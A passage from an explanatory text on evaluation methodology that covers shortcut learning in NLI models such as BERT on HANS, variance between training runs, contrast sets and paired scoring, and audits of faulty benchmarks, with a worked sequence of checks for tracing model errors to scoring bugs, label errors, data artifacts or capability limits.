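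Difficulty alone can't explain this. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But they did about equally well on both labels, getting 75% right when the answer was entailment and 77% when it wasn't. Three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

### One hundred runs of the same model

All four models are long out of date, but a follow-up study of BERT raised a problem that applies to any trained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

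On ordinary MultiNLI items, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On the HANS items where lexical overlap suggests the wrong label, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The range was even wider, from 0% to 66%, on the simplest of these items, which swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

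The training data and nearly all the starting values were the same, so they can't explain the differences. Several solutions apparently fit MultiNLI equally well, and chance determined which one each run reached. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the 100 models into two groups, one that made some use of grammar and one that treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words.

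The original HANS study trained BERT once and reported 0% on subject-object swaps. The average over the 100 runs was 19%, so that run was unlucky. Across all the items where overlap gives the wrong answer, the standard deviation between runs was 12 percentage points. Two equally good models compared with one run each could therefore easily differ by 17 points by chance.

Other failures were consistent across runs. No run scored above 14% where the subsequence heuristic fails, so an unlucky run can't be the cause. Even a failure shared by every run may come from a wrong label rather than from the model. All 100 runs disagreed with the gold label on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary items, and some of those labels look faulty. In one such item, the hypothesis attributes a statistic to a report that the premise never mentions, yet the gold label is entailment.

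### Changing the training data

To find out whether the data or the models caused the low HANS scores, McCoy and colleagues retrained the four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates (about 8% more data). BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS. Decomposable Attention scored only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap wrongly suggests entailment. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a sentence from one with subject and object swapped, whatever data it trains on. The experiment therefore traced BERT's low scores to a gap in the training data and Decomposable Attention's to a limitation of the model.

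BERT's 100% accuracy doesn't show that it learned the grammar, because it had trained on the same templates. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment several times, each time leaving six templates out of training and testing on those. BERT's accuracy on one unseen type of pair, with a prepositional phrase after the subject, rose from 25% to 97%.

The result was very different with passive sentences, where the examples added to remove one shortcut taught BERT another. One training set included passives only with false hypotheses, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". BERT then rejected every true hypothesis about a passive sentence, though it had accepted all of them before. When the training set included passives only with true hypotheses, BERT accepted every false one.

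*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min and colleagues, 2020) supports the view that BERT's problem lay largely in its training data. Adding just a few hundred syntactic examples to the training set made its models less reliant on the heuristics.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of experiment into a general method. Researchers first train a model on the original dataset, then continue training it briefly on a small part of the controlled set. Finally, they test it on the rest of the controlled set and on the original test. The method distinguishes three outcomes:

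- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the controlled set hasn't revealed a weakness in this type of model.
- The model still does badly on the controlled set. This points to a weakness in the model itself.
- The model does worse on the original test. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because their labels occur in different proportions or because only one of them contains a certain artifact.

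The third outcome occurred in *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which tested RoBERTa on judging statements about tables. Training the model on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on other altered examples but lowered its accuracy on the original tests.

The first two outcomes are ambiguous. A model that does badly after a few hundred examples may simply need more of them. One that does well may have learned the controlled set's own artifacts, a risk that *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses for question answering. Testing the model on a third dataset, built in a different way, can help. McCoy and colleagues used an existing set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. After training on the extra HANS-like pairs, BERT's accuracy on the comparisons where word overlap gives the wrong answer rose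 from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. This suggests that BERT learned something that applied beyond the templates, but not to every sentence.

### When is a generalisation test fair?

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger and colleagues, 2019) argued that some tests are unfair because the training data can't support the generalisation they require. Roughly, a model should have seen each kind of combination that the test uses. If it has seen prepositional phrases only after objects, as in "Ann saw the cat on the mat", testing it on "The cat on the mat slept" is unfair.

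*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) disputes this standard. It points out confusion over whether Geiger and colleagues meant a necessary or a sufficient condition for fair training data. It also argues that low scores on new sentence structures show only that these cases are harder than the others, not that the task is badly posed.

The three linguistically trained annotators scored 97% on HANS without any practice, so the task is reasonable. But they had known English for years, and BERT had also been trained on a great deal of English text before it was trained on MultiNLI. Other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects quite well. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MultiNLI hadn't taught it how to use that information.

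A failure on an unfair test shows how a model generalizes when its training data fit more than one rule, but it isn't evidence that the model can't learn the right one. This distinction may not matter much to someone about to use the model as it is, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to collect better data or build a different model.

### Contrast sets and paired scoring

HANS consists of artificial sentences written from scratch. A contrast set stays closer to the original test because it consists of slightly edited copies of that test's items, and the edit usually reverses the right answer.

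Elangovan and colleagues recommend scoring each original test item together with its edited copy and giving credit only if the model gets both right. They liken this to matching similar patients in medical research. One of their examples has three pairs of sentences, including "The movie is good" and "The movie is bad". A hypothetical model gets four of the six sentences right (67%), but only one of the three pairs (33%).

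Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model has accuracy p on each version and its errors on the two are independent, it gets both right with probability p². A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 81% on pairs. Someone who guesses between two labels scores 50% on single items and 25% on pairs, without using any shortcut. Wrong gold labels also lower pair scores more than single-item scores. If 5% of the labels in each version are wrong at random, a perfect model scores about 90% on pairs.

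A model that relies on a shortcut may score almost the same on pairs as one that makes independent errors. If the edit reverses the right answer but doesn't affect the shortcut, a model that uses the shortcut will give both versions the same answer and get exactly one right. If it does this on a fifth of the pairs and gets all the others right, it scores 90% on single items and 80% on pairs. With the same single-item accuracy, independent errors would give 81% on pairs, and reliably detecting that one-point difference would take more than 6,000 pairs.

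| Accuracy on single items | Pairs right, independent errors | Pairs right, errors never in the same pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 80% |
| 70% | 49% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 0% |

Paired scoring is therefore most useful when the model performs badly. A model that scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs isn't guessing. Even then, treating the results on the two items in a pair as independent is only a rough standard, because a difficult sentence usually remains difficult after a small edit. This shared difficulty raises the score on pairs and can hide the effect of a shortcut.

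The errors are more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy. When a model wrongly keeps its answer, a researcher can check whether that answer is the one the suspected shortcut would produce. Random mistakes would be spread across both labels, but nearly all the mistakes on HANS were wrong predictions of entailment.

Edits that leave the right answer unchanged test whether a model relies on the words that were changed. Elangovan and colleagues include the pair "Tom did a great job" and "Jack did a great job". This pair can expose a reliance on names but no other shortcut, so a model that pays attention only to the word "great" will get both right.

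### When the edit is at fault

A careless edit can change the right answer unnoticed, so a correct new answer from the model counts as a failure. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) measured how often this might happen. Metamorphic testing here means an invariance test, like the batch-size test, but with a small edit to the text as the change.

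They tested small models trained to classify film reviews, news stories and reports from software users. One of their methods masked each word in turn to find the one that most influenced a model's answer. They then deleted the chosen word or had a language model replace it with a milder one. Two automatic filters rejected edits that seemed to change the meaning or made the text unnatural.

Deleting the most influential word changed DistilBERT's prediction on 17.57% of the film reviews. Filtering reduced this to 1.71%, removing about nine in ten of the apparent failures. The most influential word in a film review is often the one that expresses the opinion, so the review may have no correct label without it.

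The true failure rate probably lies between the two figures, because the filters were too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Human annotators checked a sample that included 108 edits rejected by the meaning filter, and judged that 66 of them still had the right label. But one example edit that passes both filters changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model that changed its verdict to negative would arguably be right.

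Some of the remaining failures look like shortcuts. One model changed its classification of a story about European stocks when the news agency label "(AFP)" was missing. BART-large often misclassified bug reports that didn't contain the word "bug", even when they clearly described an error. The largest model in the study had about half a billion parameters, so the rates can't be applied to today's leading models, but many companies still use small models like these for routine classification.

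Edits can also introduce new artifacts. If an editor reverses every favourable review by adding "not", the word becomes a reliable sign of an edited, unfavourable review. The problem is worse if the edited copies are used for training. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that the benefit of training on edited copies depends on the kind of edit.

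### From a pattern in the data to a shortcut in the model

HANS tests heuristics that its makers had thought of in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for suspicious patterns and the test of whether a model uses them. Their method has three main steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example.
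2. A statistical test checks whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain, and then repeats the check on examples set aside for this purpose.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right label, and a second language model checks the result. If the edits significantly lower the probability that the tested model gives to the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

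On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the researchers selected 10 for the final step. These patterns included several forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label was a premise containing a word like "always" and a hypothesis containing one like "never". Neither model appeared to rely on it, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is sensible, but this example supports it only weakly. With only 27 usable edits, the test could easily have missed a real effect, and the average drop of 7.4 points was about as large as for some of the patterns they did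 count as shortcuts.

A larger concern is that the edits may change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the MultiNLI edits and found that 45 kept the label correct. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten really changed the label, even a perfect model that used no shortcuts would lower its probability for the old label by up to 10 percentage points on average, which is as large as many of the measured effects.

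The comparison between models is more convincing because both were tested on the same edits. For three patterns, BERT's predictions changed but RoBERTa's didn't change significantly. If faulty edits had caused the drops, the predictions of RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have changed too.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on sentiment words, such as "excellent" in film reviews. These words were strongly linked to the labels, but removing them had almost no effect, and none counted as a shortcut. They expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. But the edits were designed to preserve the sentiment, so other words presumably still expressed it. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on one particular list of words, but not that it understands a review as a whole.

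### Retraining on rebalanced data

If a pattern in the training data causes a shortcut, removing the pattern should weaken the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by grouping the training examples by label and by whether a pattern was present, then drawing equal numbers from each group.

The results depended on the task. Models that label online comments as toxic or harmless tend to treat any mention of certain religions or ethnic groups as a sign of toxicity. On this task, retraining only BERT's final layer on the balanced groups raised accuracy on the group with the worst results from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points.

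On MultiNLI, the same procedure lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain on HANS. The best method raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0%. It gave more weight to under-represented groups and used a second model to capture the shortcuts during training. Using the second model without the reweighting gave 63.8%, and scores varied by about 4 points between runs, so the reweighting may have contributed little or nothing.

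One likely reason is that the final layer can only recombine information from earlier layers, which stayed fixed. Recombining that information may be enough to stop a model treating a religion as a sign of toxicity, but not to make it analyse grammar. Balancing single patterns also leaves combinations of them intact, as in the theoretical example of "very good" and "not bad". So a shortcut that survives rebalancing doesn't prove that the model can't learn the task.

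After standard fine-tuning on MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, 22 points higher than BERT fine-tuned on the same data. The gaps in MultiNLI therefore harm some models more than others. RoBERTa was pretrained more extensively, which may have made the right rule easier to learn.

### Generated questions and undisclosed training data

Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on current commercial models, because the training data are secret and only the company can retrain the model. McCoy and colleagues could count how many MultiNLI examples contradicted each heuristic, add more such examples, and train BERT 100 times. Without that access, outsiders can't establish whether a test is fair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, or whether another training run would have given a different result. Contamination is also possible, since HANS and its templates have been public since 2019.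 A high score on HANS today could come from training on its examples or similar ones.

Many researchers now use programs that generate new questions, so that a model can't have memorized them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) examined one such program, CLADDER, which more than 20 other evaluations have used. It produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each with a description of which variables influence which, and usually some probabilities.

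Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when allowed to reason first. But the program that generates the questions builds patterns into every set. For many questions about whether an action would increase the chance of something, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. For questions about collider bias, which makes two unrelated causes appear linked, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation.

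A random forest, a simple classifier, scored 87% when trained on features such as these probabilities and the presence of certain phrases. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 2,000 questions and above 80% afterward. New questions therefore prevent a model from memorizing answers, but it can still learn patterns in how the program writes the questions.

The researchers then removed each question's background and its description of what influences what, which a formal solution requires, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from public copies of its data.

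Like a partial-input baseline, the deletions show that a model can often answer without the missing information, but they don't establish that it ignores the information when it is present. A sensible person who knew only that recovery was more common among treated patients would also guess that the treatment helps.

The scores by question type also fit the explanation poorly. The random forest got every collider question right, so these should be among the easiest questions for models that had learned the program's patterns. Yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 59% and 70% on them, even with reasoning. On questions that ask what would have happened under fixed rules if one thing had been different, the random forest was at chance with 49%, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. GPT-5.5 must have used something the random forest couldn't, which may be reasoning or a subtler pattern.

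Clarke and colleagues also used a second benchmark, CounterBench, which has similar questions. Every commercial model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. They take this as evidence that success on CLADDER doesn't generalise. But models of such different ability could also score this similarly because of faulty gold labels, the instruction to answer in one word, or a bug in the scoring code. Someone would need to read a sample of the questions and answers before attributing the low scores to the models.

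For future tests, Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the question-writing program and its output secret, or at least comparing every model with a simple one trained on the public data. Secrecy protects a test only until its questions leak, and it makes the test harder for others to check. The simple baseline is easier to adopt and most useful when researchers report it for each type of question. The apparently modest gap between an overall score of 94.7% and a baseline of 87%, for example, averages over questions that a trivial rule can answer and questions on which the simple model can only guess.

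## Tracing a failure to its cause

Relabelling, planted bugs and controlled test sets each measure the effect of one kind of fault. Explaining 300 wrong answers is harder, because any of these faults may be present and several can affect the same answer.

### Triage in a virtual assistant

*AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt at Facebook to automate this work. The company's virtual assistant used language models to turn requests into commands. For "Play my running playlist", the command should be to play music, with "running" as the playlist's name. The paper calls every wrong command a "bug", whether the cause is in the code, the data or the model.

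AutoNLU first looks for requests the assistant probably got wrong by choosing those on which the model was least confident. Of the 10,000 requests with the lowest confidence, out of about a million, 5,620 came from failed tasks, compared with 1,394 of a random 10,000. An automatic measure counted a task as failed if the assistant ended with an error message instead of an answer, which is only a rough sign that the command was wrong.

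People then label the chosen requests, and AutoNLU tries three explanations in order, stopping at the first that fits:

1. Rule mismatch: one of the assistant's few hand-written rules produces a command that conflicts with the gold label.
2. Mislabelled: the training data contain exactly the same request with an annotation that conflicts with the gold label, and the model's confidence in its answer is at least 0.9.
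3. Low training data: the training data don't contain the exact request.

Anything left over counts as "unknown".

The idea behind the second rule is that a model that confidently repeats an annotation from its training data has probably learned what it was taught, so the disagreement is between two annotators. For "go to home", the gold label was to open the home screen, but the training data labeled it as opening something called "home", and the model gave that answer with about 95% confidence. A person still has to decide which annotation is wrong. The rule also misses any request that doesn't appear word for word in the training data, and it applies only to confident mistakes, which a search for low-confidence predictions tends to miss.

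AutoNLU applies the third explanation, a lack of data, too readily. If the assistant misunderstands "Play my holiday cooking playlist", AutoNLU gives this explanation even when the training set includes "Play my Christmas baking playlist", which should have been enough. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

For errors of this third kind, AutoNLU generates similar requests and adds them to the training data. Retraining fixed 789 of 1,207 errors, about ten times as many as the team had fixed by hand in the previous three months. Adding the failed requests themselves worked even better on those requests. But neither result confirms the diagnosis, because a model trained on a request with a wrong gold label will usually learn that label. On other requests from real users, accuracy rose only from 93.9% to 95.0%, and on a crowdsourced test it fell from 90.9% to 90.0%, partly because the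 two sources sometimes labelled the same request differently. The evaluation tested whether AutoNLU could find and fix errors, but not whether it had identified their causes correctly.

### Diagnosis by models and experts

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) had people check the diagnoses. They studied a benchmark in which an AI agent loads data from several sources into one database and writes queries that build new tables. A table passes only if all its columns match the gold values. With an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46 of the 203 tables (22.7%) passed. The audit covered 660 columns that didn't match.

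For each of these columns, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for a query that reproduced the gold values exactly, and found one for 630 of them. Anyone can run such a query and see which change removes the mismatch, so the query is better evidence than a model's opinion. A data engineer then read all the reports and assigned each column a cause.

The engineer attributed 442 mismatches (67%) to the agent and 218 (33%) to the benchmark. In 156 of the 218, the scoring code had rejected an equivalent answer, such as a growth rate of 0.0441 where the gold value was 4.41 percent. Another 32 had ambiguous descriptions, such as "the 2010 season" in football, which could be the one that began in 2009 or in 2010. For the last 30, no reasonable query produced the gold values. In one of these, a column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" but marked those by two users who ranked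 around 306th in reputation.

Three annotators classified a random 50 of the columns and agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (kappa = 0.85). However, they worked from the model's reports, so a mistake in a report could have misled all three. The method can also miss errors in the benchmark, because a query that reproduces the gold values shows how someone could have calculated them without showing that they are right. If the benchmark's makers had combined two tables wrongly, the model might well have found the same wrong query, and the engineer would have had to notice the error.

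Zanoli and colleagues corrected the scoring code and removed the 30 columns with faulty gold values. They didn't replace the values because three engineers had written their own queries for those columns, and any two of them agreed only 58% of the time on average. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because they thought a good agent should be able to handle them. With these corrections, the agent passed 66 tables (32.5%). A second agent, whose failures nobody had audited, rose from 41 to 66, so the corrections weren't specific to the first agent. But the audit started from failures, so it would have missed any wrong gold values that the agent had matched.

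In some audits, very few of the failures are the model's fault. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that had been marked wrong on four physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 143 of the failures (57.2%) to a faulty question or gold answer, 95 (38.0%) to the grader and 12 (4.8%) to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the gold answer, √6P/18.

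The 4.8% understates how often the model was wrong. If a question or its gold answer was faulty, the reviewers had to blame the benchmark, even if the model had also made a mistake. On two of the benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the reviewers saw only the questions it failed every time, so its occasional mistakes weren't counted. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers blamed the model for 8 of 98 rejections. Yet in a separate run on the 116 questions that survived the audit, it failed 21% of single attempts. Nobody audited the 252 answers that the benchmarks accepted.

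Experts don't always agree on causes. Of the 196 physics cases with two reviews, the reviewers chose the same cause in 71%, and a third review settled the rest.

Fully automating the diagnosis brings other problems. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tested whether language models can find the step at which an AI agent first went wrong. On 55 naturally occurring failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the right step 54.5% of the time. Smaller models trained on planted errors found nearly all the planted errors in one dataset, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added text after each error. In the original records, the agent's reasoning always stopped at the planted error, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut.

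### Looking at the data by hand

In a December 2025 blog post, *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two checking some of the data, model outputs and scores for anything strange. A PhD student who did this before entering a research competition found that much of the training data made no sense. Another student's simple model scored 100% on a difficult task, which Reiter thought was probably due to contamination. In the ReproHum project, researchers noticed identical results for two systems and traced them to a bug in the script that prepared the systems' texts.

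Reiter acknowledges that this won't find everything. It works best on faults that look odd, and many don't. One of the padding bugs in the speech recognition software, for example, hardly changed the error rate. An answer that a model got right through a shortcut looks like any other right answer. A small sample can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 2% of items, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 50 will contain no examples of it. Contradictions between parts of a task are easy to miss too. Tu and colleagues used BenchGuard to find some that several rounds of human review had missed.

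AI agents leave more to inspect because their logs record each step. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to count how often a suspected cause appears in both failed and successful runs. If a software error appears in half of the failed runs and half of the successful ones, it is a poor explanation for the failures. Even a clear difference between the two rates doesn't prove causation, and they advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

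In their own case study, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents reliably solved under 2% of the excluded tasks. This result is difficult to interpret because very hard tasks would produce it as well as faulty ones, and the team had begun by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed. The evidence that the tasks were faulty therefore comes from the team's manual check of each one, not from the rise in the score.

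Logs are more useful if someone reads them early. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the worked examples given to one τ-Bench agent included test items. The researchers discovered this from the logs only after they had evaluated the agent.

### An order of checks

Inspecting a failure can suggest a cause, but confirming it requires changing one thing and measuring the difference. It makes sense to start with checks that don't require rerunning the model. Suppose a model labels 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative and gets 700 right.

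**Rescoring the saved answers** changes only the scoring code. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) rescored a tax law test whose code deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into $25,948,713. The original code accepted 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models. Keeping the decimal point raised this to between 83 and 87, and a second fix, for cases where the correct tax was zero, added four more for each model. A fix can also lower a score. Another benchmark left questions out of the average if the model's answer was missing, for example because its format was invalid. Counting these as wrong lowered one model's score from 58.0% to 47.2%.

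In the review example, the scoring code rejects "Positive." because of the full stop. Fixing this recovers 90 answers, bringing the total to 790. If rescoring had changed nothing, the researcher could have ruled out the faults that the new code corrects, but not faults that both versions share.

**Relabeling should cover passes as well as failures.** Suppose annotators who see neither the gold labels nor the model's answers relabel all 1,000 reviews, and their labels turn 60 failures into passes and 20 passes into failures.

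| Version | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 700 | 300 |
| Scoring code fixed | 790 | 210 |
| Labels also corrected, failures only | 850 | 150 |
| Labels also corrected, all items | 830 | 170 |

Auditing only the failures would have given 85%, which is 2 points too high. If relabelling everything costs too much, relabelling a random sample of the failures and another of the passes gives a rough estimate. For example, finding 5 wrongly accepted answers in a sample of 200 passes would suggest about 20 among all 790, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 45.

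Sometimes the question itself needs correcting. Xiao and Cai distinguish changes to what the model reads, which require new answers, from corrections to gold labels and scoring code, after which researchers can rescore the saved answers.

A researcher can rerun the model after changing a setting that shouldn't matter, such as batch size, and compare the answers as well as the scores. If they change by more than rounding can explain, there is probably a bug in the code that runs the model. After fixing it, the researcher has to collect and score new answers but can keep any corrected labels. This check needs computing time but no annotators, so it can come before relabelling if relabelling is expensive.

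If nothing changes, the researcher should check that the new setting took effect. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited the format of test questions to see whether models' answers would change. On two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the model because the scoring program built its prompts from a different part of the data. Anyone who saw only the results could have concluded that the models were insensitive to format. In the review example, suppose the settings do take effect and the answers stay the same.

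Splitting the errors by whether a shortcut misleads can help show whether the shortcut caused them. In the training data, exclamation marks usually go with praise. This pattern fails in 200 of the test reviews, which are either favourable without an exclamation mark or unfavourable with one. Of the 170 remaining errors, 120 fall on these 200 reviews, an error rate of 60%. The other 50 fall on the other 800 reviews, a rate of 6.25%. Similar rates in the two groups would have suggested that this shortcut wasn't the main problem.

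The misleading reviews may be harder in other ways. But guessing would produce an error rate of about 50%, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain an error rate of 60%. The researcher should also check that the errors go in both directions, since a model that mostly predicts one label could reach that rate if most of the 200 reviews have the other label.

The error rate on the other 800 reviews, 6.25%, is not a reliable baseline for estimating how many errors the shortcut caused. The shortcut gives the right answer on those reviews, so it may be preventing mistakes there, and without it the error rate might be well above 6.25%. Applying that rate to the 200 reviews gives 12 or 13 expected errors and leaves about 107 to blame on exclamation marks, which may be too many.

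The researcher now trains the model on data in which exclamation marks appear equally often with praise and criticism and, for comparison, on the same amount of the original data. Both are repeated several times because training runs differ by chance. Suppose the comparison runs still make about 170 errors, while the balanced runs average 30 errors on the 200 misleading reviews and 70 on the other 800. In that case, the training data caused most of the failures on the misleading reviews, and the rise from 50 to 70 errors on the other reviews suggests that the shortcut had been hiding some mistakes.

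The remaining 100 errors are the best candidates for capability failures, though another shortcut could still explain some of them. If balancing the data had barely helped, a limitation of the model would have been a more likely cause, but the balanced data might also have been too small or have left combinations of clues intact. Inoculation is a version of this check that requires less training, because the model is trained only briefly on a few controlled examples. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually have to stop before this step because they can't retrain the model.

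### When causes overlap

The number of errors that each check explains can depend on the order of the checks. Suppose 10 of the 60 answers that relabelling recovered also ended in a full stop. These 10 would be marked correct only after both the scoring code and the labels were fixed, so they are counted under whichever fix comes second. In the order used above, that is relabelling. In the reverse order, relabelling would have recovered 50 answers and the scoring fix 100, instead of 60 and 90. The final score is the same either way, but "scoring errors caused 90 of the failures" is true only for the first order.

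Zanoli and colleagues tested each correction separately and then both together. Fixing the scoring code alone added 15 tables and removing the faulty columns alone added 4, but doing both added 20, so at least one table needed both corrections.

Errors can also cancel out. Xiao and Cai found an example in a program written to produce the reference answer for a tax case. The program should have allowed $2,000 each for a taxpayer and a dependent father. It counted the father twice and left out the taxpayer, so its $4,000 total was still right. Removing only the double counting would lower the total to $2,000 and make the final answer wrong. When a correction makes a result worse, the correction may therefore be right, with another error still to be fixed.

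Label errors can also distort the search for shortcuts. If a favourable review with an exclamation mark has the wrong gold label, "negative", a model that correctly answers "positive" will seem to have used the exclamation mark as a shortcut. This is a good reason to correct the labels before splitting the errors.

Checks can also contain bugs. In an early version of Li and colleagues' audit, the code could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's responses on a test of truthfulness, and it counted the rest as wrong. Later, while fixing another fault, they introduced a bug. The revised code checked only the model's most likely next words, and when none of the possible answers was among them, it recorded that their edits had no effect. They noticed the bug only when they inspected the underlying probabilities after a rerun. One precaution is to change a few gold labels or answers on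 purpose before each audit and confirm that the code reports the changes.
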